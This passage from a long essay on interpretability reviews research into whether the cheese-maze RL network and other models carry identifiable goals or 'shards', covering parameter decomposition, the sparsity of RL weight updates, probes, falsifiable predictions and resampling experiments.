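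Replacing events with updates also creates two problems. First, an update normally averages over a batch of experience, so one update to the maze network could mix a run that ended at the cheese with others in which the mouse wandered about. Recording a separate gradient for each run would be closer to what shard theory means by a reinforcement event. Second, the same event can produce different updates at different times, because a gradient depends on the current weights. Reaching the cheese early in training, when the mouse can barely navigate the maze, might change the network differently from reaching it late. The autoencoder could therefore sort updates by stage of training instead of by what earned the reward.

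### Decomposing the finished weights

Drori takes the idea that directions in parameter space can be computations from a line of work called parameter decomposition. The best place to start is Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which Lee Sharkey, one of its developers, explains in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. APD strings all of a network's weight matrices together into one long vector and looks for a set of component vectors that meet three criteria:

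- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the network's actual weights.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few components as possible to process any given input.
- **Simplicity:** each component uses as little computational machinery as possible. APD measures this by adding up the ranks of the component's matrices. A matrix of rank one responds to a single pattern in its input and writes a single pattern to its output.

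Requiring simplicity rules out a decomposition whose only component is the whole network. Such a decomposition would be perfectly faithful and would use just one component on every input, but nobody would learn anything from it.

To train for minimality, APD runs the network on an input and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then runs the network again with only the top few components and adjusts them so that the output matches the original.

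APD takes a lot of computation because every component is as large as the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), or SPD, instead uses rank-one pieces, each within one layer, and learns to predict which pieces matter for a given input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extend this approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method switches off pieces it predicts are unimportant, in the combinations most likely to damage the output. This is a harder test than switching off random combinations, as SPD does.

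These methods decompose the trained network without using its training history. A component that meets all of APD's criteria might qualify as a computation, but it could have come from training on any of many different rewards or, in a language model, from pretraining on ordinary text.

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) presents the existing method closest to Drori's, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D). L3D compares the network's output on one input with its output on another, randomly chosen input, and computes the gradient of the difference with respect to the weights. It then learns a set of directions in weight space, a few of which can be combined to approximate any of these gradients. Drori's proposal is roughly L3D with reinforcement learning updates in place of the gradients.

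Chrisman and colleagues tried L3D on a toy network that compresses five input features into two hidden units. L3D found five directions, one for each feature, although the reconstruction error was 19%. Moving the weights along one direction mostly changed the network's outputs on inputs that contained the corresponding feature. The method is equally likely to find a direction or its opposite. This doesn't matter for locating a circuit, but anyone looking for shards would need to know which way reinforcement moved the weights.

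### What the proposal would cost

Drori foresees three practical problems. The recorded updates would take up a lot of memory. The autoencoder would have too many parameters to train. And it might not be possible to rebuild each update from a reasonably small number of dictionary vectors, which he puts at around 100.

The first two problems are serious for a language model with 7 billion parameters. At four bytes per weight, one update takes up 28 gigabytes, so storing all 8,000 updates from a long run would take 224 terabytes. An autoencoder with 10,000 dictionary vectors would need 7 × 10^13 numbers for the decoder and as many again for the encoder, making it 20,000 times the size of the model it is meant to explain.

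To save memory, Drori suggests recording only a small subset of the weights, or training the autoencoder during the reinforcement learning run so that only the latest updates need storing. To make the autoencoder smaller, he points to L3D's low-rank directions. A full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-one matrix of the same size can be written as two lists of 4,096 numbers, about 2,000 times fewer numbers in total.

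A shortage of examples may be harder to fix. Eight thousand updates are fewer than the 10,000 dictionary vectors, so the autoencoder could memorise every update as its own "shard" and reconstruct them all perfectly. Many runs are much shorter. Separate gradients for each run or each answer would provide more examples but bring back the storage problem.

The maze network would be much easier to start with. It has 3.5 million parameters, so each update takes 14 megabytes and 100,000 updates would take 1.4 terabytes. An autoencoder with 1,000 dictionary vectors would have 7 billion parameters, which is large but trainable. Researchers would have to repeat the training run and record its updates, and could then check whether any of the vectors were related to cheese.

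Nobody appears to have published a trial of the proposal, on this network or any other. Drori says only that maybe someone should try it.

### Are the updates sparse enough?

Drori finds some hope for the third problem in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared published language models before and after reinforcement learning, and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. When they repeated two of the reinforcement learning runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same models. This fits a common intuition that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens or weakens a few circuits that a language model already has.

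However, the changes were spread fairly evenly over almost all the layers. The change to each weight matrix also had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so it can't be written as the sum of a few rank-one matrices. This is a problem for the low-rank remedy, although it describes the total change over a whole run, and the individual updates might have lower rank.

Mukherjee and colleagues think the updates are sparse mainly because the models trained on text close to what they would have written anyway. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. If they are right, sparse updates are not unique to reinforcement learning.

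Later work suggests that much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Language models usually run on weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, while the training program keeps a more precise 32-bit copy. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% are unchanged after rounding. A change has to be larger than roughly 1/256 of a weight to show up, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. A typical step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the rounded value would change only after about 26 steps in the same direction.

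*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same gap. More than 99.4% of the 32-bit weights changed between synchronisations, and the sparsity appeared only after they were converted to the shorter format.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, also call the sparsity superficial, but they think rounding only partly explains it. Using a check better suited to bfloat16, they found that 36% to 92% of the weights stayed the same over a whole run. The sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They argue that reinforcement learning makes its larger changes in the same regions of a given model each time, and that rounding then hides the small changes elsewhere. In five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, the sets of changed weights in one layer overlapped by about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.43 expected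 by chance.

If much the same weights change whatever the training data, the location of an update is better evidence about the starting model than about what earned the reward, so a goal would be hard to infer from it. The direction of the change may be more informative. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning do not converge on shared principal directions in the way that supervised models do. Two runs could therefore change many of the same weights in different directions. A trial of Drori's proposal would need to find out whether those directions depend on the goal or only on chance.

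The rounding also makes it misleading to save storage by recording only visible changes. Miahi and Belilovsky can record these changes for a 7-billion-parameter model in about 140 megabytes per step, or about 1.1 terabytes for 8,000 steps. But if 26 small updates together move a weight, this record would show one jump at the last step. An autoencoder would then attribute the whole change to what the network was doing at that step. A history of reinforcement therefore requires the 32-bit updates, which are dense.

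Even after rounding, each step changes 70 million weights, or 1 per cent of 7 billion. The proposal requires a different kind of sparsity, because Drori hopes to describe each update with about 100 dictionary vectors. That can work only if millions of weights regularly change together in fixed proportions. They may well do so, but the number of unchanged weights does not show whether they do.

### Telling networks apart by their training

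A less ambitious approach is to ask whether a finished network carries any trace of what it was trained for. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from a predictive definition. They compare how likely a policy would be if someone had picked a random reward function and solved for a good policy, and how likely it would be if someone had picked the policy itself at random. The ratio of the two is its goal-directedness. It is hard to calculate directly, so they generate equal numbers of policies in both ways and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, then

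goal-directedness = p / (1 − p).

A policy with p = 0.8 scores 4, and one that the classifier can't assign to either class scores 1. A stricter version favours sparse reward functions, which reward only a few situations, because a policy has to look further ahead to do well on them.

In random worlds with ten states and four actions, the best clue to whether a policy came from a reward function was whether it chose to stay where it was. Policies from reward functions did so less often.

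Xu and Rivera then tried something similar on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, using next-word prediction instead of rewards. They fine-tuned copies of the model on maths problems, counting errors on every token (a word or part of a word) for some copies and on only one or ten tokens per text for others. They trained a classifier to tell the one-token copies from the all-token copies by their activations. On copies fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems, it rated the one-token copies as the most sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token and then the all-token copies.

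The classifier had clearly found a trace of training that carried over to new data, but it is much less clear that the trace has anything to do with goals. All the copies were learning to predict the same kind of text, and none had a target that the others lacked. A copy that learns from one token per text also gets far less feedback, so the classifier may have detected how much each copy had learned. Xu and Rivera call their evidence preliminary, and the link from sparse losses to sparse rewards is only an analogy.

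Rajcic and Søgaard got the opposite result when they ran probes on the raw weights of up to 1,000 small networks. The probes performed at chance, and non-linear probes did no better than linear ones. The networks were linear, and each task was to separate a different pair of clouds of random points. The researchers concede that the probes may be to blame, but they favour the explanation that different mechanisms can carry out the same function, which philosophers call multiple realisability. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights.

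A network's weights determine everything it does, so someone could run each network on points from both tasks and see which task it solves. Unless one solution happens to work for both tasks, the weights must contain that information, and the probe's failure to extract it does not show that it is absent.

A network with two weights shows how this can happen. It multiplies its input x by a, then multiplies the result by b. One task requires a positive output for positive x, and the other requires a negative output. The weights (1, 2) and (−1, −2) both solve the first task, while (1, −2) and (−1, 2) both solve the second. The average weights are (0, 0) for both tasks, so no straight line separates the two pairs and a linear probe cannot classify them all correctly. However, the sign of a × b always identifies the task. A non-linear probe could learn to multiply the two weights, but in a larger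 network it would have to learn a sum of many such products from at most 1,000 examples. The paper doesn't give the depth or width of its networks, so it is hard to judge how difficult the classification was. One check would be to multiply each network's weight matrices together before giving them to the probe, which removes the differences that don't affect the output.

Sorting points into two groups is a goal only in a very loose sense, because these networks don't act over time and nothing in their environment can be nearer or further away. Even with a better probe, a failure to tell two sorting rules apart would be weak evidence about cheese-seeking.

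Multiple realisability limits what researchers can claim about networks in general. If they retrained the maze network from a different random start, different channels would probably track the cheese, and a detector built for the original channels would be useless. But this limit doesn't affect the resampling experiment, which compared one network before and after an edit.

But a version of the problem can arise inside a single network. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that one system might contain several algorithms for pursuing the same goal. A failed ablation would then be hard to interpret, and a researcher who found one real cause could wrongly conclude that it was the only one.

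The different starting points may explain why Xu and Rivera's classifier succeeded where these probes failed. All their models began as the same copy of Llama, so a given activation probably meant much the same thing in each. Drori's proposal has a similar advantage, because all the updates in a run apply to one network. Comparing shards from separately trained networks would be much harder.

### Imprints spread through the network

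A more basic objection to looking for shards in the weights is that nothing in training confines each shard to one place. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, changes any weight in the network where a change would improve the result. A history of cheese rewards might therefore change every layer slightly, leaving no part of the network identifiable as the cheese shard.

The usual reply is that this depends on how the weights are described. Suppose a shard changes four weights by 0.5 each, so that the change is spread over all four. If we choose new axes, one of which points along (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the same change lies entirely on that axis. There is no particular reason to expect the original axes to match the steps of the algorithm that the network has learned. Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence that where training changes the weights depends partly on the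 choice of axes. When they rotated parts of a model's weights in a way that left its behaviour unchanged, the weights changed by different runs no longer overlapped.

There is also evidence that a better description of a network can capture as one piece a computation that is spread across several of its parts. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the pieces of their language model's attention layers typically spanned several attention heads, the units engineers build into such layers, and that many of these pieces had interpretable roles. They also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

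This reply is not enough on its own, though, because any change to the weights, however arbitrary, lies along a single axis in some coordinate system. A direction should count as a shard only if it also helps to reconstruct updates from parts of training that the autoencoder never saw, and those updates come from similar situations. Moving the weights along that direction should also change behaviour in those situations and have much less effect elsewhere.

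Even then, it might not be the only good description. Sharkey told Filan he was undecided about whether networks have a true decomposition or researchers just prefer the shortest explanation that works. Without settling this question, a researcher can still use a direction to predict and change behaviour, but can't claim to have found the network's one true list of shards.

Better axes also can't recover something that isn't in the weights. A language model generates text by repeatedly processing its own output, so some of its longer computations run partly through that text. If it pursues a goal by writing a plan and then following it, the weights may contain tendencies to plan and to follow plans, while the target appears only in the written plan.

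## Stating in advance what would refute the claim

If researchers find no shards in a network's weights, it is unclear how much that should count against shard theory. Readers of the early posts complained that the theory made too few falsifiable claims. One told Turner that he used words such as "motivations" without defining them, so nobody could tell whether his statements conflicted with anyone else's.

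*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, an essay from a training programme for alignment researchers, treats shard theory as a set of related claims that should be judged separately. Several don't involve shards, such as the claims that people learn most of their complex values during their lifetimes and that rewards shape an agent's computations without becoming what the agent pursues. According to the essay, the statement that shards are context-dependent computations that once led to reward is closer to a definition than a claim. Its writer thought this definition was so broad for agents like the maze network that it was hard to derive predictions that were both falsifiable and non-obvious.

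Turner has conceded much of this. As the essay notes, he said that calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake, and he told critics that it needed more precision, which was why he had started the maze project. But he argued that people can grade a prediction even when the theory behind it is informal. He predicted, for example, that the mouse would sometimes pursue the cheese and sometimes head for the corner. Anyone can check that prediction, but it is weak because it rules out only a mouse that always makes the same choice, so a mouse that chose at random at every decision square would pass.

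### Five claims instead of one

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that an explanation of a network's internals is valid only if it is falsifiable and traces the causal steps from input to output. "The mouse turned left because it wanted the cheese" explains the turn by its purpose, which they class as a different kind of explanation. To make it mechanistic, a researcher has to say which activations encode the cheese's position and how later layers use them.

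They also give three criteria, adapted from earlier work by Harding, for saying that a pattern of activations represents some property:

- **Information:** the activations correlate with the property well enough for a probe to read it.
- **Use:** removing that information makes the network worse at its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** copying the information into activations that lacked it makes the network more likely to mistake the input for one that has the property.

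Evidence could contradict the claim on any of the three criteria. If a false cheese position in the edited channels never misled the mouse, those channels would not represent the cheese's position, even if a probe could read it from them accurately. But a representation of the walls could meet all three criteria without being a goal.

Researchers can test the claim "this network has goal G" by treating the four conditions of the working definition as separate claims and adding a fifth, separability. Each can be false while others are true. The table sets out the five claims for the cheese goal. The thresholds marked "suggested" do not come from a published source and are only starting points.

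| Claim | Observation that would refute it | Control | Threshold fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content: the mouse seeks the cheese | The mouse enters the side passage about as often without cheese there | The same mazes with an unrelated object in place of the cheese | At least 20 percentage points more often with cheese (suggested) |
| Context: the goal is more active when the cheese is near | Distances in the maze do not help to predict the mouse's choice | Always guessing the commonest outcome; distances shuffled between mazes | At least 5 points more accurate on new mazes (suggested) |
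| Causal use: certain channels direct the mouse to the cheese | Moving the represented cheese changes the mouse's choice no more often than a control edit | Activations from a maze with cheese in the same place; a random direction of equal size | At least twice as many changed choices as with the control (suggested) |
| Origin: rewards for reaching cheese produced the goal | Networks that never received those rewards seek cheese just as often | Untrained networks; networks trained on another reward | At least 8 of 10 retrained networks seek cheese, and at most 2 of 10 controls (suggested) |
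| Separability: the goal can change while the rest stays intact | Every edit that reduces cheese-seeking does similar damage to corner-seeking | A random direction of equal size; an edit aimed at an unrelated target | Cheese-taking falls by at least 50% and corner-reaching by no more than 25% (from TurnTrout's questionnaire) |

A failure in any row except the last would mean abandoning at least part of the claim. Two goals can share machinery, so a failure in the last row would not show that the network lacks the goal.

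Each control addresses a different mistake. Cheese is a distinctive colour in the image, so a probe might well find its position even in an untrained network, which has no learned goals. A random direction of equal size shows what happens when an edit merely disturbs the network. When Mini and colleagues added random numbers about as large as the entries of their cheese vector, the mouse's behaviour became partly incoherent. Such a mouse may reach the cheese less often simply because it has become worse at everything. An unrelated target shows whether an edit affects the named goal in particular.

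Testing the origin claim requires several retrained networks. One network can't confirm or refute a claim about what a reward produces, because the goal a network learns can depend on chance. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports on more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of the maze that Langosco and colleagues used to compare colour with shape. The agents' preferences depended on which colour channel of the image they had arbitrarily learned to use for detecting the goal object. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change an agent's preference.

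A threshold is also of little use without enough mazes. Suppose a control edit changes the mouse's choice in 11% of mazes, so that the threshold for causal use is 22%. With 200 separate mazes for each edit, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.11 × 0.89 / 200 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 200) ≈ 0.037,

so a difference of 11 points is about three standard errors. With 30 mazes for each, the standard error is about 0.095, and a difference of that size could easily be chance.

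How strict to be depends on what the result is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that guarantees about a critical system require a more precise explanation than rough steering does. Because the maze network's results are already public, the thresholds above could be a real test only in new experiments on that network or on a network that nobody has examined yet.

### The 2023 questionnaire

Turner's team tried to commit itself in advance, and its members recorded their predictions throughout the project. After the first phase of experiments, but before publishing the results, Turner posted a questionnaire so that readers could record theirs, and promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive. The questionnaire tested readers' expectations more than the team's, because the team already knew some of the answers.

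Many of the questions had numerical thresholds, so forecasters couldn't later reinterpret a vague word such as "usually". One asked whether the team could easily send the mouse to a range of places in at least 75% of random mazes by editing no more than a given share of the network's 32,768 activations. Readers gave a probability for each of four limits, from 0.01% (three activations) to 10%, and for "not possible". The 0.1% limit allowed edits to 32 activations. Another question asked how likely it was that the policy's top-ranked move would also be the move rated highest by the value head, a second output of the network that estimates future reward, at least 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% or 99.5% of the time.

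The questions about internal goals were much less exact. Readers had to divide 100% between three hypotheses:

- The network has a single mesa-objective that it plans over, "in some reasonable sense".
- It has several contextually activated goals.
- It has something weirder than either.

Four readers assigned the single objective probabilities of 0.5%, 10%, 10% and 80%. The reader who chose 0.5% gave 99% to "something weirder" and, for several contextual goals, wrote "depends on your definition" instead of a number.

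If the answers must add up to 100%, only 0.5% remains for contextual goals. That might be reasonable if each goal needs its own separate module. But if a network has contextual goals whenever its tendency to seek cheese varies with distance, the second hypothesis would be very likely, and the 99% would have to fall.

One common way to score a forecast is to take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. If the second hypothesis turned out to be true, a reader who had given it 60% would score −ln(0.6) = 0.51. The score of the reader who left it undefined would depend on the definition chosen later. It would be 5.3 if the missing probability was 0.5%, or 0.11 if a looser definition had raised it to 90%.

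This reader handled the problem better on another question. Asked whether the network stored some influences on its decisions in an obviously interpretable way, they gave a probability of 99% if detecting the cheese in the early layers counted, and 15% if only the inputs to the final linear layer counted. Either forecast can be scored once someone chooses an interpretation. Another reader objected to a question about "a substantial number" of interpretable channels and instead gave an 80% probability that there were five. The team later reported eleven channels that track the cheese.

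In some questions, the team asked readers to forecast what it "will conclude", such as whether it would decide that the policy combined a part that pursues cheese with a part that pursues the corner. The reader who had asked for a definition answered "conclude what you want". Because the team would be judging its own question, readers were forecasting its opinion of the network rather than the network itself.

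### How the questions resolved

In the forum post, Mini and colleagues inferred that the network had not learned a single misgeneralised goal, and added that recent forecasters had expected this. In their later paper, they concluded that the network pursues multiple, context-dependent goals, which was the second hypothesis. Nobody had said beforehand what would distinguish several contextual goals from something weirder, and the mazes in which the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner could support either hypothesis.

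One question was whether changing an interpretable activation would change where the mouse goes. The answer is fairly clearly yes, since raising a single activation in one of the cheese channels often did. The question about sending the mouse to a range of places has a less clear answer. In the discussion under the post, Turner roughly guessed that editing about 11 activations would work half the time for places in the top left and 14% of the time for places in the bottom right. Eleven activations are 0.034% of the total, which is within the 0.1% limit, but whether those success rates are high enough depends on which places make up the "range".

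A reader's more specific forecast also had a problem. The reader gave a 75% chance that the team would be unable to reach a 33% success rate in "the top-left or bottom-right" of very large mazes by editing fewer than 10% of the activations. Turner guessed that the forecast was wrong about the top left and correct about the bottom right.

Other questions stayed open. In the post, the team hoped to release results later on linear probes and on agreement with the value head. Turner said that the team did not have answers to every question, and that he had included some so that readers couldn't guess what it had found. He had promised a retrospective, but the team does not appear to have published one, so there is no complete public score for the forecasts, or for shard theory against its rivals.

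The best advance prediction on record is that straight-line distance would affect the mouse's choices. Turner expected this from shard theory and proposed testing for it before the project began. The first analysis supported the prediction, but when the team repeated the analysis on another 10,000 runs, straight-line distance did not help predict the choices in some of the regressions, and they did not know why. The prediction deserves some credit, but less than the first result suggested.

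### When a test fails

Refuting observations are rarely as decisive as they look in a table, because every test also relies on assumptions other than the claim. A failed test of the cheese goal could mean that the network has no such goal, but it could also mean that the probe was too simple, that the researchers looked at the wrong layer, or that their edit was too weak. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

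A small calculation shows how much these assumptions matter. Let g be the probability that the goal exists and s the probability that the test works, and treat the two as independent. Suppose the test always succeeds when both are true and otherwise always fails. After a failure,

P(goal exists | failure) = g(1 − s) / (1 − gs).

With g = 0.5 and s = 0.6, a failed test lowers the probability that the goal exists only to 29%. If researchers had first checked the test and raised s to 0.95, a failure would lower that probability to 5%. A failed test can be strong evidence against a goal only if researchers had good reason to trust the test beforehand.

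A reader of the questionnaire warned that someone who records only a prediction can explain away its failure and keep the assumptions they are most attached to. The reader suggested recording two predictions, one for the case where an assumption holds and one for the case where it doesn't.

The maze project illustrates the problem. In their forum post, Mini and colleagues measured how much the mouse's action probabilities changed when they replaced the activations of the eleven cheese channels with those from another maze. The average change over 30 mazes was 1.26% when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze and 0.88% when it was in the same place. For eleven other channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Turner found these results a bit weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were right. The team suspected that they had picked channels with an unusually large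 effect on behaviour, and that averaging over the whole maze hid large changes at a few important squares.

The figures of 40% and 11% in the later paper come from a different measure, which counts only changes in the most likely action at the decision square. This measure is well justified because the two goals require different moves at that square. But the team reported it after a weaker result with the first measure, so it is less convincing than if they had committed to it at the start.

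The cheese vector is an example of a better response to failure. A vector from one maze usually had no effect in another. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that subtracting the vector hid the cheese at one particular place. If so, a vector should work in any maze with cheese in that place, and it often did. The mouse should also behave exactly as it would with no cheese, but it only sometimes did. The suggestion could have failed either check, and the second showed that it was incomplete.

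Some rules would make it harder to rescue every claim:

1. **Check the equipment first.** Try the probe and the edit on something the network is known to use, such as the mouse's own position. If they fail there, a later failure on the cheese goal means little. If they succeed, "the probe was too weak" becomes a poor excuse.
2. **List the layers, edit sizes and measures in advance.** If each of 15 layers has a 5% chance of a false positive and the layers are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%. The team tuned the size of its single-activation edit by hand on one maze, which is fine as long as that maze is not part of the test.
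3. **Make each excuse predict something new.** If the probe was too simple, a more flexible one should succeed on new mazes without doing equally well on an untrained network.
4. **Limit the number of repairs.** Two is a reasonable suggestion. After that, the claim counts as unsupported until someone proposes a new version and tests it from the beginning.

The first rule has a limit, because research tools also rest on theoretical assumptions. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers who use a sparse autoencoder assume that the network represents its features linearly and uses few of them at a time. They may agree about the data and still disagree about what it means.

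Claims also need to be stated in advance for tests that seem to succeed. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a separate study of the same network, describes internal components that sometimes push the mouse towards the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. The mouse moves in whichever direction has the greater total push. A reader remarked that this was basically a shard theory picture, and the writer agreed, though they had not thought of it while writing. But components that serve both goals also count against a separable cheese shard. It would be clearer whether the finding supports or undermines the shard account if someone had stated the separability claim beforehand.

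### A single objective in stronger agents

Even if the maze network has several goals, more capable agents may not. In a forum discussion of the results, a reader predicted that as agents became more capable, a single objective pursued by reasoning about consequences would describe them better than shards would. The reader expected this to happen at or below human level. Turner disagreed and offered to bet. He thought shards already described GPT-4, then the leading language model, better than a single objective did.

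Turner also thought the maze network was capable enough to be informative. A version with a quarter of the channels in each layer had learned to reach the cheese every time in training, so the full network had more capacity than it needed for that task. But he thought search was very awkward to implement in a deep convolutional network. If so, the hypothesis that this network plans towards a single objective was unlikely to hold from the start, and its failure here is weak evidence about systems that can search more easily.

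The reader proposed a test with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a model of the environment alongside the part that chooses actions. Researchers would train it with the cheese in the usual top-right region, then move the cheese. The original network had reached the cheese in about 70% of test mazes with a decision square. The reader offered even odds that a medium or large version of DreamerV3 would exceed 90%, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 99%. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by more than 90% and very surprised by more than 99%. The code for the algorithm and the mazes was already public, but nobody seems to have published a result.

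The bet has clear thresholds, but it might not settle the argument, because a network could reach the cheese 99% of the time with one strong cheese-seeking reaction and no planning. The training mazes could also affect the score. The reader expected that scattering the cheese over 25 random squares in training would be enough to produce a pure cheese-seeker, and Turner agreed that this could bring the network closer to one. A high score for DreamerV3 would therefore mean more if the original algorithm, trained on the same mazes, still scored about 70%.

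A more direct test would compare how well the two theories predict individual choices. Suppose an agent values the cheese at v and the corner at c, and discounts both by a factor γ for every step it has to take. At a decision square m steps from the cheese and n steps from the corner, it should choose the cheese when

vγ^m > cγ^n, or m − n < ln(v/c) / ln(1/γ).

The right-hand side is the same in every maze, so only the difference in steps should matter. If straight-line distances improve the predictions once m and n are known, this version of the single-objective theory is wrong.

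Existing evidence counts against it. The strongest predictor in the team's first analysis was the straight-line distance between the cheese and the top-right corner. In one maze, the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near that corner, but in another it would not make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner.

Somebody who favours a single objective could reply that cheese is worth more near the corner. Enough adjustments of this kind can make an objective fit any set of choices. Before running the DreamerV3 test, both sides should therefore list the maze features their models may use and allow themselves the same number of adjustable parameters. They should then compare the models' predictions on new mazes. A suggested threshold for winning is a lead of at least 5 percentage points in accuracy.

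Even if the single objective won, the result would be evidence only about the agent's choices. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network from one that also matches its internal steps. Only evidence about the internal steps could show that the network plans over its objective, which was the questionnaire's first hypothesis.

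## Finding the internal part and showing that behaviour depends on it

To learn about a network's internal steps, researchers first have to find the relevant activations among many thousands. When a goal has a visible target, such as the cheese, they can work in this order:

1. **Find activations that vary with the target.** Move the cheese, keep the rest of the maze the same, and see which activations change.
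2. **Check that a probe can read the information.** Train a simple probe on those activations and test it on new mazes. It should do better than the same kind of probe on the raw image or on an untrained network.
3. **Intervene.** Change the activations without changing the image, and see whether the mouse moves as the claim predicts. As a control, make a similar edit that leaves the represented target where it was.

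### Eleven channels

Mini and colleagues began their search with the cheese vector. The team built an editor for changing mazes by hand and a display that redrew the activations after each change. Peli Grietzer then looked through the channels that the cheese vector affected. In channel 55, he saw positive values at the cheese and negative values elsewhere. When the cheese moved left, the positive values moved left too.

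Grietzer set the whole channel to zero and compared the mouse's behaviour in dozens of mazes. The mouse was reliably a little less drawn to the cheese, and Grietzer saw no other change. The team then moved the cheese around, inspected the 128 channels at that layer by eye, and found that 11 tracked it. A channel's grid is coarser than the maze, so an activation corresponds to a small patch of the maze rather than a single square.

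Some of these channels seem to have much less influence than others, so a channel can apparently track the cheese closely and still have little effect on the mouse's choices. When the team put a false cheese signal into channel 42, the signal affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. An analysis of gradients also suggested that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently. In their later paper, Mini and colleagues list seven of the eleven channels as "effective" for steering the mouse, leaving out channel 42 and three others.

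### What the resampling test rules out

The main causal evidence is a resampling test, which replaced the activations of the eleven channels with activations copied from a second maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the second maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

Both versions of the test use activations from a maze with different walls, so they should disturb the network about equally, and disturbance alone should not produce the 29-percentage-point difference between the two figures. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, because the standard error of the difference is about 4 points if we treat the two sets of results as independent.

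The 11% rules out the neatest version of the team's hypothesis. If the eleven channels carried the cheese's position and nothing else that mattered, swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place would never change the mouse's choice. There are several possible reasons why it sometimes does:

- The channels may also carry information about the walls, perhaps those near the cheese.
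- They may carry traces of the mouse's own position. In the version of the test that the team describes in their forum post, they stored one set of activations from the second maze and used it wherever the mouse stood in the first, so any such trace would have been out of date.
- Some choices may have been close. If the network gives one move a probability of 41% and another 40%, a tiny disturbance can reverse their order.

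Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the walls around the cheese and the mouse's square the same in both mazes, and recording how far the probabilities moved. The channels' negative values are a less likely explanation, because the team's edits to channel 55 steered the mouse about as well when they overwrote its negative values with smoother ones.

The 40% figure counts any change in the most likely action, including changes that don't take the mouse towards the false cheese. Resampling removes the signal for the real cheese as well as adding one for the false cheese. In most of the published examples with the false cheese in the bottom right, the mouse headed for the top right. Some of the 40% may therefore come from the mouse losing the signal for the real cheese and heading for the top right corner by default.

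The edit may have worked even in the other 60% of mazes, where the mouse's choice didn't change. The false cheese may lie down the same branch as the real one, or so far away that the mouse would ignore even real cheese there. To check, one could move the real cheese to the same place in each maze and count how often the choice changes. If moving the cheese changed the choice in 50% of mazes, an edit that changed it in 40% would be 80% as effective.

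The controls are incomplete. The team reported the results for eleven randomly chosen channels only as an average change in action probabilities, so we don't know how often eleven random channels would change the mouse's choice at a decision square.

### Why reading is not enough

In a later study of the maze network, a researcher trained probes at many points between the image and the output to tell whether a maze contained cheese. The mazes had no walls, and the training examples covered every combination of mouse and cheese positions. Half of the examples had no cheese.

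The probes detected cheese perfectly at most layers. Each probe could use only a limited number of activations, chosen for how well they correlated with the presence of cheese. A probe needed more than 100 activations to detect cheese accurately near the start of the network, but only one at the layer with the eleven cheese channels.

The probes detected the cheese wherever the mouse stood. The researcher had expected the later layers to stop representing it when the mouse was far away, because distant cheese had little effect on the mouse. In a separate comparison of mazes with and without cheese, the mouse's moves changed markedly near the cheese and hardly at all further away. The effect on the most sensitive layer also shrank sharply once the mouse was about four squares away along the diagonal.

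The network's design probably explains part of this. The network consists largely of residual blocks, which add their results to the activations they receive instead of replacing them. Information about the cheese can therefore pass through to later layers whether or not anything uses it.

The probe was right 90% of the time even at the output, but that doesn't show that distant cheese affected the mouse's moves. Mini and colleagues explain in a footnote that the network has 15 outputs for only five actions, because Langosco and colleagues used the same design for several games. Seven of the outputs mean "stay put", and the program adds their probabilities. If cheese made one of the seven more likely and another less likely by the same amount, a probe could detect the difference even though the mouse behaved the same.

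The study is limited evidence about the cheese goal. The network had never seen mazes without walls in training, and its moves in the middle of an empty maze looked fairly arbitrary even without cheese. The researcher also made no edits, so we can't tell from the probes whether the network ignores distant cheese or gives it some weight that other influences usually outweigh. But a probe can't show when the goal is active if it detects cheese equally well where cheese affects the network's moves and where it doesn't.

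### Plans in Sokoban

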